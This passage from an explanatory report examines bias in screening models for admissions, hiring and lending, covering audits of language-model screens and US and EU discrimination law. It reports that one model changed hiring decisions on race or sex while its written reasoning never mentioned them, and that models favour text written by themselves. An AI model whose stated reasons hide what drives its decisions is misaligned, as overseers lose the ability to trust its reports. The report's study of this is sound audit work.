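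The first is redaction, in which a language model finds each sign of the applicant's name and sex, and software replaces it with something neutral, such as "they" for "she". The researchers counted sorority membership as a sign of sex, but not interests such as nursing, engineering or ballet, which only correlate with it.

The second is marginalization, which uses the same marked-up document to create a male version and a female version. The screening model scores both, and the applicant's final score is a weighted average:

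final score = w × score(male version) + (1 − w) × score(female version)

Both methods always pass a correspondence test, because redaction turns the male and female versions into the same document and marginalization gives them the same average. But passing the test doesn't show that a model is free of the prejudice in its labels.

Suppose the recorded scores are 2.5 points too high for men and 2.5 points too low for women, and the redacted documents still contain clues to the applicant's gender. By the reasoning behind Proposition 2, a model that fits the recorded scores perfectly adds 1.5 points when a document is 80% likely to be a man's and subtracts 1.5 points when it is 20% likely to be. Changing the name and pronouns doesn't affect the model's score in either case, so the test measures a bias of zero.

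### Scoring documents on criteria chosen by experts

Isley and colleagues' own method records only the information that experts consider relevant, rather than removing suspect information from a document. A language model grades the document on each criterion in a rubric, and the screening model receives the grades instead of the text.

They developed their rubric with the admissions staff of a master's programme in public policy. They began with the staff's scoring guide, watched the staff work, and looked for missing criteria whenever an early model disagreed sharply with the staff's judgement. The final rubric had 396 items: 335 from transcripts, 39 from recommendation letters, 14 from essays and eight from resumes. The items included grades in calculus, the strength of a recommendation and years of work in each sector.

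To test it, the researchers used 1,112 applications from the 2025–26 admissions round. Staff had given each one a score from 4 to 20, which the researchers treated as the true label. They created biased labels by adding a random amount to every man's score and subtracting a random amount from every woman's. The average amount ranged from zero to 2.5 points, so the largest average gap they introduced between men and women was five points.

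The ordinary model used embeddings of the resumes, essays, letters and transcripts, which came to about 1,000 numbers per applicant. It also used some structured data, but no column for sex. The researchers trained it by ridge regression to predict the biased scores, and assumed the programme would admit the 20% of applicants with the highest predictions. They judged the quality of this group by its members' original scores.

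The embeddings revealed applicants' sex almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.6%. Switching a file from female to male raised the estimated probability that it came from a man by 0.91 on average. At the largest artificial bias, Proposition 2 therefore predicts that the model will favour the male version of an application by about 3.9 points, and the measured bias broadly followed the formula. As the bias in the labels grew, the share of women among admitted applicants fell almost to zero. The quality of the admitted group also fell, because less qualified men took the places of better qualified women.

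The researchers compared this model with the alternatives. They plotted the results for admitted applicants as curves, which the last column describes.

| Input or method | AUC for predicting sex | Gap between male and female versions | Applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of the original text | 99.6% | Grows with the bias in the labels | Almost no women at the largest bias; quality falls |
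| Embeddings of redacted text | 81.3% | Close to zero by design | Fewer women and lower quality than with the rubric |
| Embeddings made uncorrelated with sex | Not reported | Moderate | Lower quality than with the rubric |
| Average of male and female versions | Not reported | Close to zero by design | Better than most alternatives, but far fewer women than with the rubric |
| Rubric scores | 61.7% | Close to zero | The best balance of men and women, and the highest quality |

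Redacted text still reveals a lot about a person's sex after the obvious signs are gone. Rubric scores reveal much less, though 61.7% is better than guessing.

Marginalization did worse than the rubric, probably because it underrated women. Even with no artificial bias, the model based on embeddings favoured the female version of an application by about 0.64 points, although the estimate is imprecise. The staff's scoring doesn't seem to explain this preference, because men and women with similar rubric scores had received similar admission scores. More likely, the embeddings missed some of the women's strengths, such as details of their academic record, and signs of sex partly made up for the missing information. Averaging the male and female versions removed that compensation without supplying the information.

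A model that used both the rubric and the embeddings predicted the biased labels better than a model that used only the rubric, but predicted the original scores worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theorem on dropping features describes this pattern.

### How far to trust the result

The results were similar with other types of regression, random forests and a different embedding model. They were also similar when the artificial bias favoured white applicants instead of men, although the researchers did not create versions of the applications that differed by race.

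However, the main test gave the rubric an advantage. The researchers built it from the same staff's guide, revised it to capture what the staff looked for, and then treated the staff's scores as the correct answers. A rubric designed to explain those scores should predict them well. If the staff were wrong about what makes a good student, the rubric would have the same mistake built in, and the test would not reveal it.

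A second test partly addresses this. For students who enrolled in 2024, the researchers replaced the staff's scores with first-year grades in quantitative courses and added artificial bias to the grades. The rubric model again chose students with better real grades than the embedding model did, and the mix of men and women it chose changed less as the bias grew. These grades are better evidence than the staff's opinions, but they exist only for people the programme admitted.

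The form of the artificial bias also matters. In the main test, prejudice depended only on an applicant's sex, which the rubric leaves out. The researchers tried another version in which the labels favoured graduates in business, economics and engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric includes an applicant's subject, so the model learned to overvalue these degrees. It still showed no gap between male and female versions of the same application, and still admitted more women than the embedding model. But the quality of those admitted fell as the bias grew, and eventually dropped below that of the embedding model's choices. (The researchers had exempted these subjects from the usual shrinking of weights in ridge regression, which probably made the effect stronger.)

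Biased labels can distort the weight a model gives a legitimate criterion, even when everyone agrees that the criterion belongs in the rubric. If women do more public service and the people assigning the labels undervalue women, the model may give public service too little weight.

A shorter list of features costs less to use but selects applicants less well. When the model used random subsets of its features, the gap between male and female versions stayed near zero, but the quality of the admitted group fell. The researchers used only one family of language models to grade the documents, and a few of the grades shifted detectably when the applicant's apparent sex changed.

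### What hiring and credit would require

Isley and colleagues expect similar results wherever experts can state clearly what they are looking for, including in hiring, but they have tested only one admissions programme. An employer would first need a measure of performance that doesn't come from the people who wrote the rubric, such as blind-graded work samples. It would then need to check that the rubric model chooses people who do better on that measure, and that the language model grades documents from each group with equal accuracy.

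The test should also use real prejudice, because recruiters may penalize a career break or a part-time job as well as an applicant's sex. It could use the records of recruiters whose behaviour researchers have already measured with matched fictitious resumes. Since biased labels can distort the weights, the employer should also compare the trained model with a simple version in which experts set the weights. If the simple version does as well, the employer doesn't need the biased records. Writing the rubrics could still take too much of the experts' time, because a rubric for accountants won't suit warehouse staff.

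Lending resembles the experiment less. A lender's inputs are mostly numbers already, so using a rubric would amount to choosing variables, and the lender can observe repayment instead of relying on an official's opinion. Averaging out the trait suits lending better, but Tenev tested it on loan officers' decisions, not on defaults. Before adopting it, a lender would have to show that the scores stay stable when it retrains the model and still predict repayment accurately in each group. Accurate prediction in each group may be impossible if, as in the renting example, the groups differ in risk for reasons missing from the data.

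## Language models that screen applicants

Isley and colleagues used a language model only to grade documents and still trained a separate model on past admission scores. An employer can skip that training by giving a general language model a job description and a resume and asking it whether to interview the applicant.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) built such a screen for teaching jobs at a large Texas school district. For each applicant, the model received the job requirements, the resume and a transcript of recorded interview answers. It then wrote a summary and gave ratings from 1 to 5, including an overall hiring recommendation, without using the district's past decisions.

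An employer that works this way doesn't choose a target variable or supply labels. The closest substitute is the prompt, the written instructions given to the model. If the prompt asks only for a "strong candidate", the model's earlier training determines what counts as strong. The employer also can't repair or reweight the training data, because it doesn't have that data.

### Where the preferences come from

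In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. In post-training, developers train it to follow instructions, using example answers and ratings from people or other models. A company may then fine-tune the model by training it further on the company's own records. Finally, someone writes the prompt. Any of these steps could lead the model to favour one kind of applicant.

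Post-training is the step that researchers have isolated best. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten models before and after it. They used invented candidates for 177 occupations and stated each candidate's sex, race and disability outright. Converted from the logarithms in the paper, the differences in selection rates are roughly:

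| Otherwise identical candidates | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 3% more often | 13% more often |
| Black compared with white | 2% more often | 10% more often |
| Disabled compared with non-disabled | 3% less often | 8% less often |

Before post-training, the models hardly responded to qualifications either. Post-training raised the weights on qualifications by 235–352%, the effects of sex and race by about 400%, and the effect of disability by 152%. Much of the change may therefore have come from the models starting to distinguish between candidates at all. Relative to qualifications, sex and race came to matter somewhat more and disability somewhat less.

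This supports the guess that post-training causes such gaps, made in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the teaching study. But the comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of ratings from that of example answers. Wang and colleagues also examined the safety examples used to post-train Olmo 3, a model with public training data. Texts that argued for equal treatment of disabled people were 34% less common than similar texts about gender and 40% less common than those about race. That may explain the disability penalty, but it is a correlation in one family of models.

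The evidence on pretraining is less direct. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three models that convert documents into embeddings. The researchers added names to 554 resumes and selected the 10% most similar to each of 571 job descriptions. White names did significantly better in 85% of tests, and white men beat Black men in every one. However, to reflect the US population, the researchers had used white names that were about 5.5 times as common as the Black men's names in a large collection of web and other text. When they used equally common names, Black names did better in 52% of tests and white names in 22%. How often a name appears in text therefore seems to affect an applicant's rank, separately from the race the name suggests.

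Fine-tuning a language model on a company's hiring decisions would turn those decisions into labels, so the model would presumably reproduce any prejudice in them, as in the women's club example. None of the experiments described here tested this. The effect of the prompt is much better documented.

### Experiments that change the name

Gaebler and colleagues took 801 real applications and made eight versions of each, with names and pronouns that suggested a man or a woman from one of four racial groups. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The models generally gave women moderately higher ratings than men, and Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants higher ratings than white ones. The racial gaps were smaller in Mistral's models.

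An, Huang and colleagues ran a larger experiment on several models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*. It covered about 361,000 invented resumes, according to the researchers' own summary, VoxDev's *AI in hiring*. Women received higher scores than equally qualified men, but Black men received lower ones.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the broadest recent test, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to invite fictional applicants to phone screens for 6,006 real entry-level jobs. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically white. A separate test compared men's and women's names. The table shows the difference in invitation rates for five models.

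| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.1 points, favouring white names | 1.9 points, favouring men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None detected | 5.8 points, favouring women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 point, favouring Black names | 2.1 points, favouring women |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7 points, favouring Black names | 0.2 points, favouring women |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None detected | None detected |

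Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap, 3.0 points in favour of Black names. Most decisions didn't depend on the name. GPT-3.5 Turbo treated both applicants alike in 94% of pairs. In the rest, it invited only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias has reversed since 2023. The newer models they tested show a consistent pattern, but the only 2023 model they tested was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gives limited evidence of how earlier models behaved. The newest model in the study came out in April 2026, and the results may not hold for models released since.

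A test that compares only men with women, or only Black with white applicants, could miss effects that raise or lower both groups' scores. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) therefore also included resumes without names. One Gemini model scored an underqualified applicant lower when the resume had a man's or a woman's name than when it had none, while a Claude model scored a well-qualified applicant higher with either name than with none. In *FAIRE* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B on average scored the original resumes higher than versions altered to suggest any racial group.

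### Why the results point in different directions

Even tests of models called GPT-3.5 differ on which sex the models favour. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes one such test, JobFair, which used real anonymized resumes from health care, finance and construction. For another, in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) produced male and female versions of 2,484 resumes with the same education and work history.

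| Experiment | Task | Sex favoured by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Invite to a phone screen, yes or no | Men |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate a teaching application from 1 to 5 | Women |
| JobFair | Evaluate a resume in one of three industries | Women |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Men |

OpenAI has released several versions under this name, which may explain part of the disagreement. The tasks also differ. A model that has learned from text that men earn more could estimate a higher salary for a man without being more likely to recommend him for a job. The question in the prompt acts partly as a target variable, so changing it can change the penalty.

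In the study by Keita and colleagues, all five models estimated average salaries about 1–3% higher for men. But the male resumes contained words such as "decisive", and the female ones words such as "empathetic". When the researchers gave both versions the same descriptions and told the model to act as an ordinary recruiter, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models tested. When they told it to act as a senior expert with fairness training, this happened in only one.

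Results also conflict because some tests resemble real hiring more closely than others. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave four open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, a simple prompt that told them not to discriminate. The models showed racial gaps of less than two percentage points. When the researchers added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, in favour of Black applicants.

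GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6–9 points when given information about Meta. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, but gaps returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Claude 4 Sonnet, which had rejected nearly everyone. Deleting Meta's praise for diversity from the description made little difference.

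The bias a test finds also depends on whether the model assesses applicants one at a time or chooses between them. Suppose it gives the same resume a score of 71 with one name and 70 with another. The name has no effect if everyone above 60 gets an interview, but the first name wins every time if the two applicants compete for one place. A small but consistent preference can therefore disappear in a test with a cut-off and look overwhelming in a forced choice. Choosing also introduces order effects. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* cites a study of 22 models by Rozado, which found that nearly all favoured women and that an applicant's position in the prompt also affected the choice.

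Some models summarize resumes for recruiters instead of choosing applicants. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined nearly a million summaries of 1,073 invented resumes and found that changing the name mainly affected the evaluative language, not the facts. A test that compares only scores would miss this, although the wording could influence the recruiter's decision.

### Models that favour their own writing

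Applicants now use language models to write resumes, and employers may use the same models to read them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested this situation with 2,245 resumes written before such tools were common. They had models write a new opening summary for each resume, based on the rest of it. Each model then chose between its own summary and the applicant's.

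After statistical adjustments for the quality of the writing, five large models still strongly favoured their own summaries. The researchers measure this by the difference between two probabilities:

self-preference = P(chooses its own) − P(chooses the human's)

GPT-4o's figure was 82 points, which means it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the applicant's about 9%. The adjustments may not capture everything that makes a summary good, but three models also tended to choose their own summaries when human judges preferred the applicant's.

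In simulated shortlists for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23–60% more likely to get an interview than those who wrote their own summaries. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. Employers did not ask for this preference, and a demographic audit would detect it only if the groups being compared used these tools at different rates.

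"Self-preference" may be too narrow a name, because GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own by a margin of 39 points. The model may favour a style that many language models share, in which case an applicant wouldn't need to guess which model the employer uses.

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. They told the evaluating model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text, and they had it vote alongside two much smaller models. The last row of the table, which isn't from the study, shows what a vote with two coin flips would achieve.

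| Self-preference, in points | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82 | 79 | 72 |
| Instruction to ignore the author | 61 | 30 | 60 |
| Vote with two small models | 30 | 23 | 29 |
| Vote with two coin flips | 41 | 40 | 36 |

If two small models voted at random alongside the large model, they would agree with each other half the time and decide the result, favouring each summary equally often. This would halve any preference the large model has, but it would also make the choice more random. Most of the improvement from voting is no larger than this, so an employer should check that the small models can recognize a good applicant before giving them a majority.

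### Mortgage applications

Language models can also penalize people in lending, sometimes in the opposite direction from the hiring tests. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents in five US states. They made a second version of each, keeping the applicant's finances the same but replacing the neighbourhood's relative income and percentage of minority residents with those of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area.

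Three of the four small models tested denied the original applications significantly more often than the altered ones. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones. A version of this model fine-tuned for finance had a smaller gap there, denying 50.4% and 37.3%. This is some evidence about the effect of fine-tuning, but not about fine-tuning on a lender's own past decisions.

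The fourth model, Mistral 7B, made nearly the same decisions for both versions. But when it denied both, it usually gave more reasons for denying the one from the minority neighbourhood. Applicants use these reasons to decide what to fix before reapplying, so an audit of approvals alone would have missed this disadvantage.

Llama 3.1 8B also had the largest gap in favour of Black names in the hiring study by Gao and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because one test changed a name and the other changed figures about a neighbourhood. Post-training may teach a model to respond favourably to a Black applicant's name without changing how it treats a neighbourhood statistic that looks like financial risk, though neither study tested this explanation.

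The mortgage experiment is a severe test in some ways. Its prompt stated the percentage of minority residents, which a lender could leave out. The two neighbourhoods' relative incomes could also differ slightly, so race may not account for the whole gap. Real lenders had denied all the original applications, so the results may not apply to stronger ones. Agarwal and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Bowen and colleagues, who stated applicants' race directly in 6,000 applications based on 1,000 real records. GPT-4 Turbo's decisions also differed by race in that experiment.

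### Testing the remedies

Telling a model not to discriminate is easy but doesn't work reliably. Karvonen and Marks found that four different instructions worked in the simple setting but failed in the realistic one. When Gaebler and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to follow federal guidelines on employment discrimination, the gaps changed only modestly. In the mortgage study, adding a warning to the prompts that using neighbourhood demographics would be illegal did not consistently reduce the gaps, and in some cases increased them.

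Removing names has a different weakness, because other details can still reveal an applicant's race and sex. Gaebler and colleagues deleted names, pronouns and other obvious signs of both, but the groups' selection ratios changed relatively little. A simple model could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately from what was left. Isley and colleagues found the same with redacted admissions files. Even a single clue can affect a model's choices. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous resumes, models favoured applicants from two historically Black colleges over those from two mostly white ones.

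Karvonen and Marks then tried editing the model's internal representations. As a model reads, it converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers, v. The researchers averaged these lists for texts about white people and for texts about Black people, and used the difference to find a direction, u, associated with race. They then set every list to the midpoint, b, along that direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

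If texts about white people averaged 4 along this direction and texts about Black people averaged 2, the edit would set both to 3. The researchers did the same for sex and repeated the edit at every layer of the model.

This reduced the gaps in all four open models to under 2.5 percentage points, and usually to under one. It also worked when the only clue was the college, although the researchers had found the directions using a separate set of invented texts. The edited models scored 0.1 to 3.7 points lower on a standard test of general knowledge. The average interview rate changed by at most 1.8 points in the simple setting, where there was little bias to remove.

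This edit has the best evidence of the fixes tested in realistic settings, but it requires access to the model's internal numbers, so an employer that sends resumes to a company's commercial model over the internet normally can't make it itself. The tests measured only bias between men and women and between Black and white applicants, so they don't show whether the edit would remove a penalty for disability or age.

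Reading a model's explanations is not a safe way to check for bias. Karvonen and Marks found 63 resumes for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the researchers altered the applicant's apparent race or sex, and none of its written reasoning mentioned either.

### What invented files can't show

A model could pass every name-swap test and still produce very unequal shortlists, because these tests can't detect penalties for proxies such as career breaks.

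Gaebler and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5's ratings of the real applicants by race. Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white ones to get the top rating of 5, but white applicants were more likely to get at least a 4. Because the estimates were imprecise and the researchers had no measure of who would teach well, they couldn't tell whether the model was biased or the groups' qualifications differed. But the reversal shows that an employer's choice of cut-off can determine which group appears to benefit.

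These experiments also leave out parts of a deployed system. A vendor may write its own prompt, combine the model with other software or switch to a newer model, and a recruiter may overrule the result. The experiments therefore can't show how often a particular product rejects people unfairly, the kind of question at issue in the lawsuit against the software company Workday.

An employer can better estimate whether its own system penalizes a trait by running matched resumes through it, using its actual prompt and cut-off, and repeating the test whenever the model changes. It should also compare the selection rates of real applicants, because matched resumes miss penalties for features that differ between groups. Neither test shows whether the system picks people who do the job well. That requires performance records, which are subject to the problem of selective labels because they exist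 only for people the employer hired.

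## What the law requires of training data and variables

American courts mostly judge a screening model by its results, so the data behind it matter mainly as evidence in a lawsuit. The European Union's AI Act regulates the data directly, but its requirements for hiring and credit models don't apply until December 2027.

Three US statutes cover most of the decisions discussed so far: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 for hiring, the Fair Housing Act for renting and mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) for all credit. All three forbid disparate treatment. Courts have long recognized disparate-impact claims under the first two, but whether ECOA allows them is now in dispute.

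### The target

A disparate-impact case under Title VII has up to three steps. In the women's club example, the rejected women would first show that the model, with a 60% cut-off, selects women at only 60% of the men's rate. The firm must then prove that its screen is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the women can still win by identifying an equally useful alternative that has less disparate impact and that the firm refuses to adopt. They could propose the same model without the club as an input, which passes every qualified applicant.

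The choice of target matters most at the second step, because this firm can show only that its model predicts what its managers decided. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected similar evidence from a paper mill that had defended its hiring tests by comparing workers' scores with their supervisors' rankings. The Court objected that nobody could tell what criteria the supervisors had used.

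The federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule let an employer use lateness, absence or length of service as a measure of success without a full job analysis, but only if it can show that the measure is important in that job. They also warn about bias in supervisors' ratings. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidance on disparate impact, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawal would remove official advice on choosing a target, but employers would still have to prove job-relatedness because Congress wrote that test into Title VII.

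Lenders have more freedom. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, allows a model to use age as a predictive factor only if the scoring system is statistically sound. The lender must base the system on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants, design it to serve a legitimate business interest such as reducing bad debts, and validate it by accepted statistical methods. These conditions don't specify whether a late payment, a write-off or a lost profit makes someone non-creditworthy, so a lender could probably defend any of the targets that ranked Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev differently.

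### The examples

The Supreme Court also objected to the paper mill's sample. The mill had tested the link between scores and performance on experienced white workers, but its job applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white. An employer that trains a model on its current staff could face the same objection. Federal law places no general duty on the employer to collect better records, but it may lose its defence if its records are poor.

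The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to check their training data in advance. High-risk systems include those for selecting job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, but the Act doesn't list private landlords' tenant screening. Providers must document where their data came from, how they labelled them and what they assume the data measure. They must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

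The duty to state what the data measure may prove the most useful of these. If it had applied to the hospital model, the manufacturer would have had to write down that it was using cost to represent the need for care, and others could have challenged that assumption. Requiring data to be free of errors is a weaker safeguard, because a database can accurately record a prejudiced manager's decisions. Representative data are also hard to obtain when outcomes are known only for accepted applicants.

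If a system continues to learn after its release, the Act also requires the provider to reduce the risk that biased outputs will become inputs for later decisions. This rule covers a model that a lender retrains on its own approvals, but the Act doesn't require the lender to approve anyone at random to find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone them. They will now apply to hiring and credit systems from 2 December 2027. Until then, applicants in the EU rely mainly on older laws, including those against indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact.

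### The protected trait as an input

Under US employment law, a model that uses a protected trait such as sex isn't lawful just because it predicts better. The Los Angeles water department once required women to pay more into its pension fund than men because women live longer on average. Nobody disputed the statistics, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled that the department had discriminated, because Title VII protects individuals and many women don't live longer than the average man. Since 1991, Title VII has also forbidden employers to adjust test scores or set different cut-offs by race or sex. This appears to rule out the separate cut-offs that Lipton and colleagues recommended, at least for hiring tests.

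Regulation B allows a statistically sound credit-scoring system to use age as a variable, provided that an elderly applicant's age doesn't count against them, but it allows no other protected trait. The model that used sex to correct the errors found in the audit of online loans would therefore be unlawful, even though it would have helped women. It is less clear whether a lender may train a model with race as an input and then average race out before scoring anyone. The finished model gives the same score to applicants who differ only in race, but race has still influenced its weights.

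Regulation B still allows lenders to collect some protected information for self-tests of their models. While the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) was revising the regulation in 2026, several commenters asked it to confirm that lenders may also estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance. It declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces ECOA against many non-bank lenders, is openly hostile to the usual method of estimating race from surnames and addresses. It cites criticism that the method often misclassifies minorities, though such errors can also hide a real disparity between racial groups.

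European privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, which makes many of these tests difficult. The AI Act therefore lets providers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, avoid sharing it with other organizations, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Sex and age are not in this specially protected category, so a company can test for bias against women or older people without relying on this exception.

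### Proxy variables

A company that picks a proxy in order to exclude a group commits disparate treatment, even if the variable looks neutral. If the company had no such purpose, applicants need a law against disparate impact to challenge the model, and even then it is hard to win if the model is accurate.

In the college example, an employer that rejects all graduates of less selective colleges accepts 60% of applicants in group A and 20% in group B. Despite this disparity, the employer has evidence that the variable predicts performance, so to win, the rejected applicants need an alternative that works about as well. They may have to train one on the employer's data, which they can usually get only after the case is well under way. For this reason, Barocas and Selbst expected most models that accurately predict a legitimate outcome to survive a Title VII case. The search at Upstart shows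 that alternatives can exist, but the company cooperated with that search.

Some states have written rules about proxies. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring and, separately, from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected class. The postcode rule wouldn't obviously cover Evolv's measure of distance from work, which is in miles, but the rule on discriminatory effects could if using the distance led to discrimination.

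California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, are broader. They define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected trait, and forbid employers to use automated systems or selection criteria, including proxies, that discriminate. The definition is no more precise about how strong a correlation is too strong than the limits discussed earlier. The regulations also make an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, relevant evidence. They require employers to keep data from automated systems for four years, which may make it easier for rejected applicants to learn what a model used. From January 2027, separate California privacy rules will require many businesses to notify people of automated decisions about jobs, housing and loans, and to give them some rights over those decisions.

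Colorado went further in 2024 with a law requiring reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law, which starts on 1 January 2027, drops the duty of care and relies on notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions, correction of wrong data and human review. These measures can help an applicant whose file contains a mistake, but a penalty the model learned from thousands of other people's files won't show up as a mistake in the applicant's file. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that employers in Connecticut have been unable to use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim since October 2026.

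### The 2026 change to Regulation B

From 1977 until 2026, Regulation B referred to an "effects test". Under this test, a lending practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful, whatever the lender intended, unless it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removed this language and added a statement that ECOA does not provide for the test. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

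Under a new official comment on the rule, a neutral criterion is still unlawful if it functions as a proxy for a protected trait and the lender "designed or applied" it intending to help or harm people because of that trait.

In the earlier example, a lender that rejects everyone in the northern postcode accepts 80% of group A and 40% of group B, although the postcode doesn't predict default within either group. Under the effects test, the lender would have had to justify this disparity, and its only evidence would have been the accuracy it gained by guessing people's group. Under the new rule, the CFPB would have to prove that the lender intended to discriminate. The rule therefore also seems to narrow the older idea of a close proxy, which people often understood to depend on what a variable predicts rather than why a lender chose it.

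Suppose the lender then discovers that the postcode works only by revealing race, and keeps it because it raises profits. It is unclear under the rule whether this counts as intent, and the CFPB left the courts to decide what evidence is sufficient. In constitutional cases, the Supreme Court has required proof that someone acted because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. If courts apply that standard here, the lender might be safe. But it would be safer still if it had never run the test, so the rule creates a bad incentive to avoid testing.

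ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits, which the CFPB reads as a ban on intentional discrimination only. The CFPB points out that the Supreme Court found disparate-impact liability in statutes that refer to effects, such as the Fair Housing Act's ban on making a home "otherwise" unavailable because of race. ECOA has no such phrase. Until 2026, regulators relied on a 1976 Senate report, which stated that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB now considers the report insufficient to outweigh the statute's text.

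Opponents reasonably reply that the section of the Fair Housing Act that covers mortgages doesn't mention effects either, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB answers that a nearby exemption for property appraisers would make no sense unless Congress had such claims in mind, and that ECOA contains nothing similar. Both readings are plausible, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA allows these claims.

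Two lawsuits now challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the advocacy group Rise Economy and two companies that analyse lending for bias, BLDS and SolasAI, sued in Washington on 27 May 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor). The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). That suit also challenges the rule's limits on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups and its narrowing of the ban on discouraging applicants.

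### Who can still bring a claim

An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In a June opinion for the FTC, *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), the Justice Department concluded that ECOA covers only intentional discrimination. On 7 August, the FTC announced that its two commissioners had voted unanimously to stop pursuing disparate-impact claims in any context. It will still bring disparate-treatment cases under ECOA. The FTC also agreed to relax obligations it had imposed on two car-dealer groups in earlier cases.

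None of this repeals a statute. Title VII itself provides for disparate-impact liability, so agencies can't remove it. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* acknowledges that it doesn't override state or local law. The legal position in December 2026 is roughly as follows.

| Decision | Federal agencies on disparate impact | Private lawsuits for disparate impact | States |
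|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Low priority | Allowed under Title VII; a separate statute covers age | Can use their own laws, as in Illinois and California |
| Renting | Low priority | Allowed under the Fair Housing Act | Can use their own laws |
| Mortgages | The CFPB and FTC won't use ECOA | Allowed under the Fair Housing Act; disputed under ECOA | Depends on the state |
| Car loans, credit cards and most other loans | The CFPB and FTC won't use ECOA | Disputed under ECOA | Depends on the state |

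The change therefore matters most for borrowers who are not buying a home. They can still sue under ECOA and ask a judge to reject the CFPB's reading, since courts ultimately decide what a statute means. Two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA, though with little analysis, and two have assumed without deciding that the statute allows them. But ECOA protects lenders who follow an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes the regulation down, so winning one of the two lawsuits might not help someone whom a lender rejected while the rule was in force.

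State law may be a more dependable basis for disparate-impact claims than federal law. Massachusetts alleged disparate impact in its 2025 settlement with Earnest, and the state housing claims against SafeRent survived alongside the federal ones.

### Mobley v. Workday

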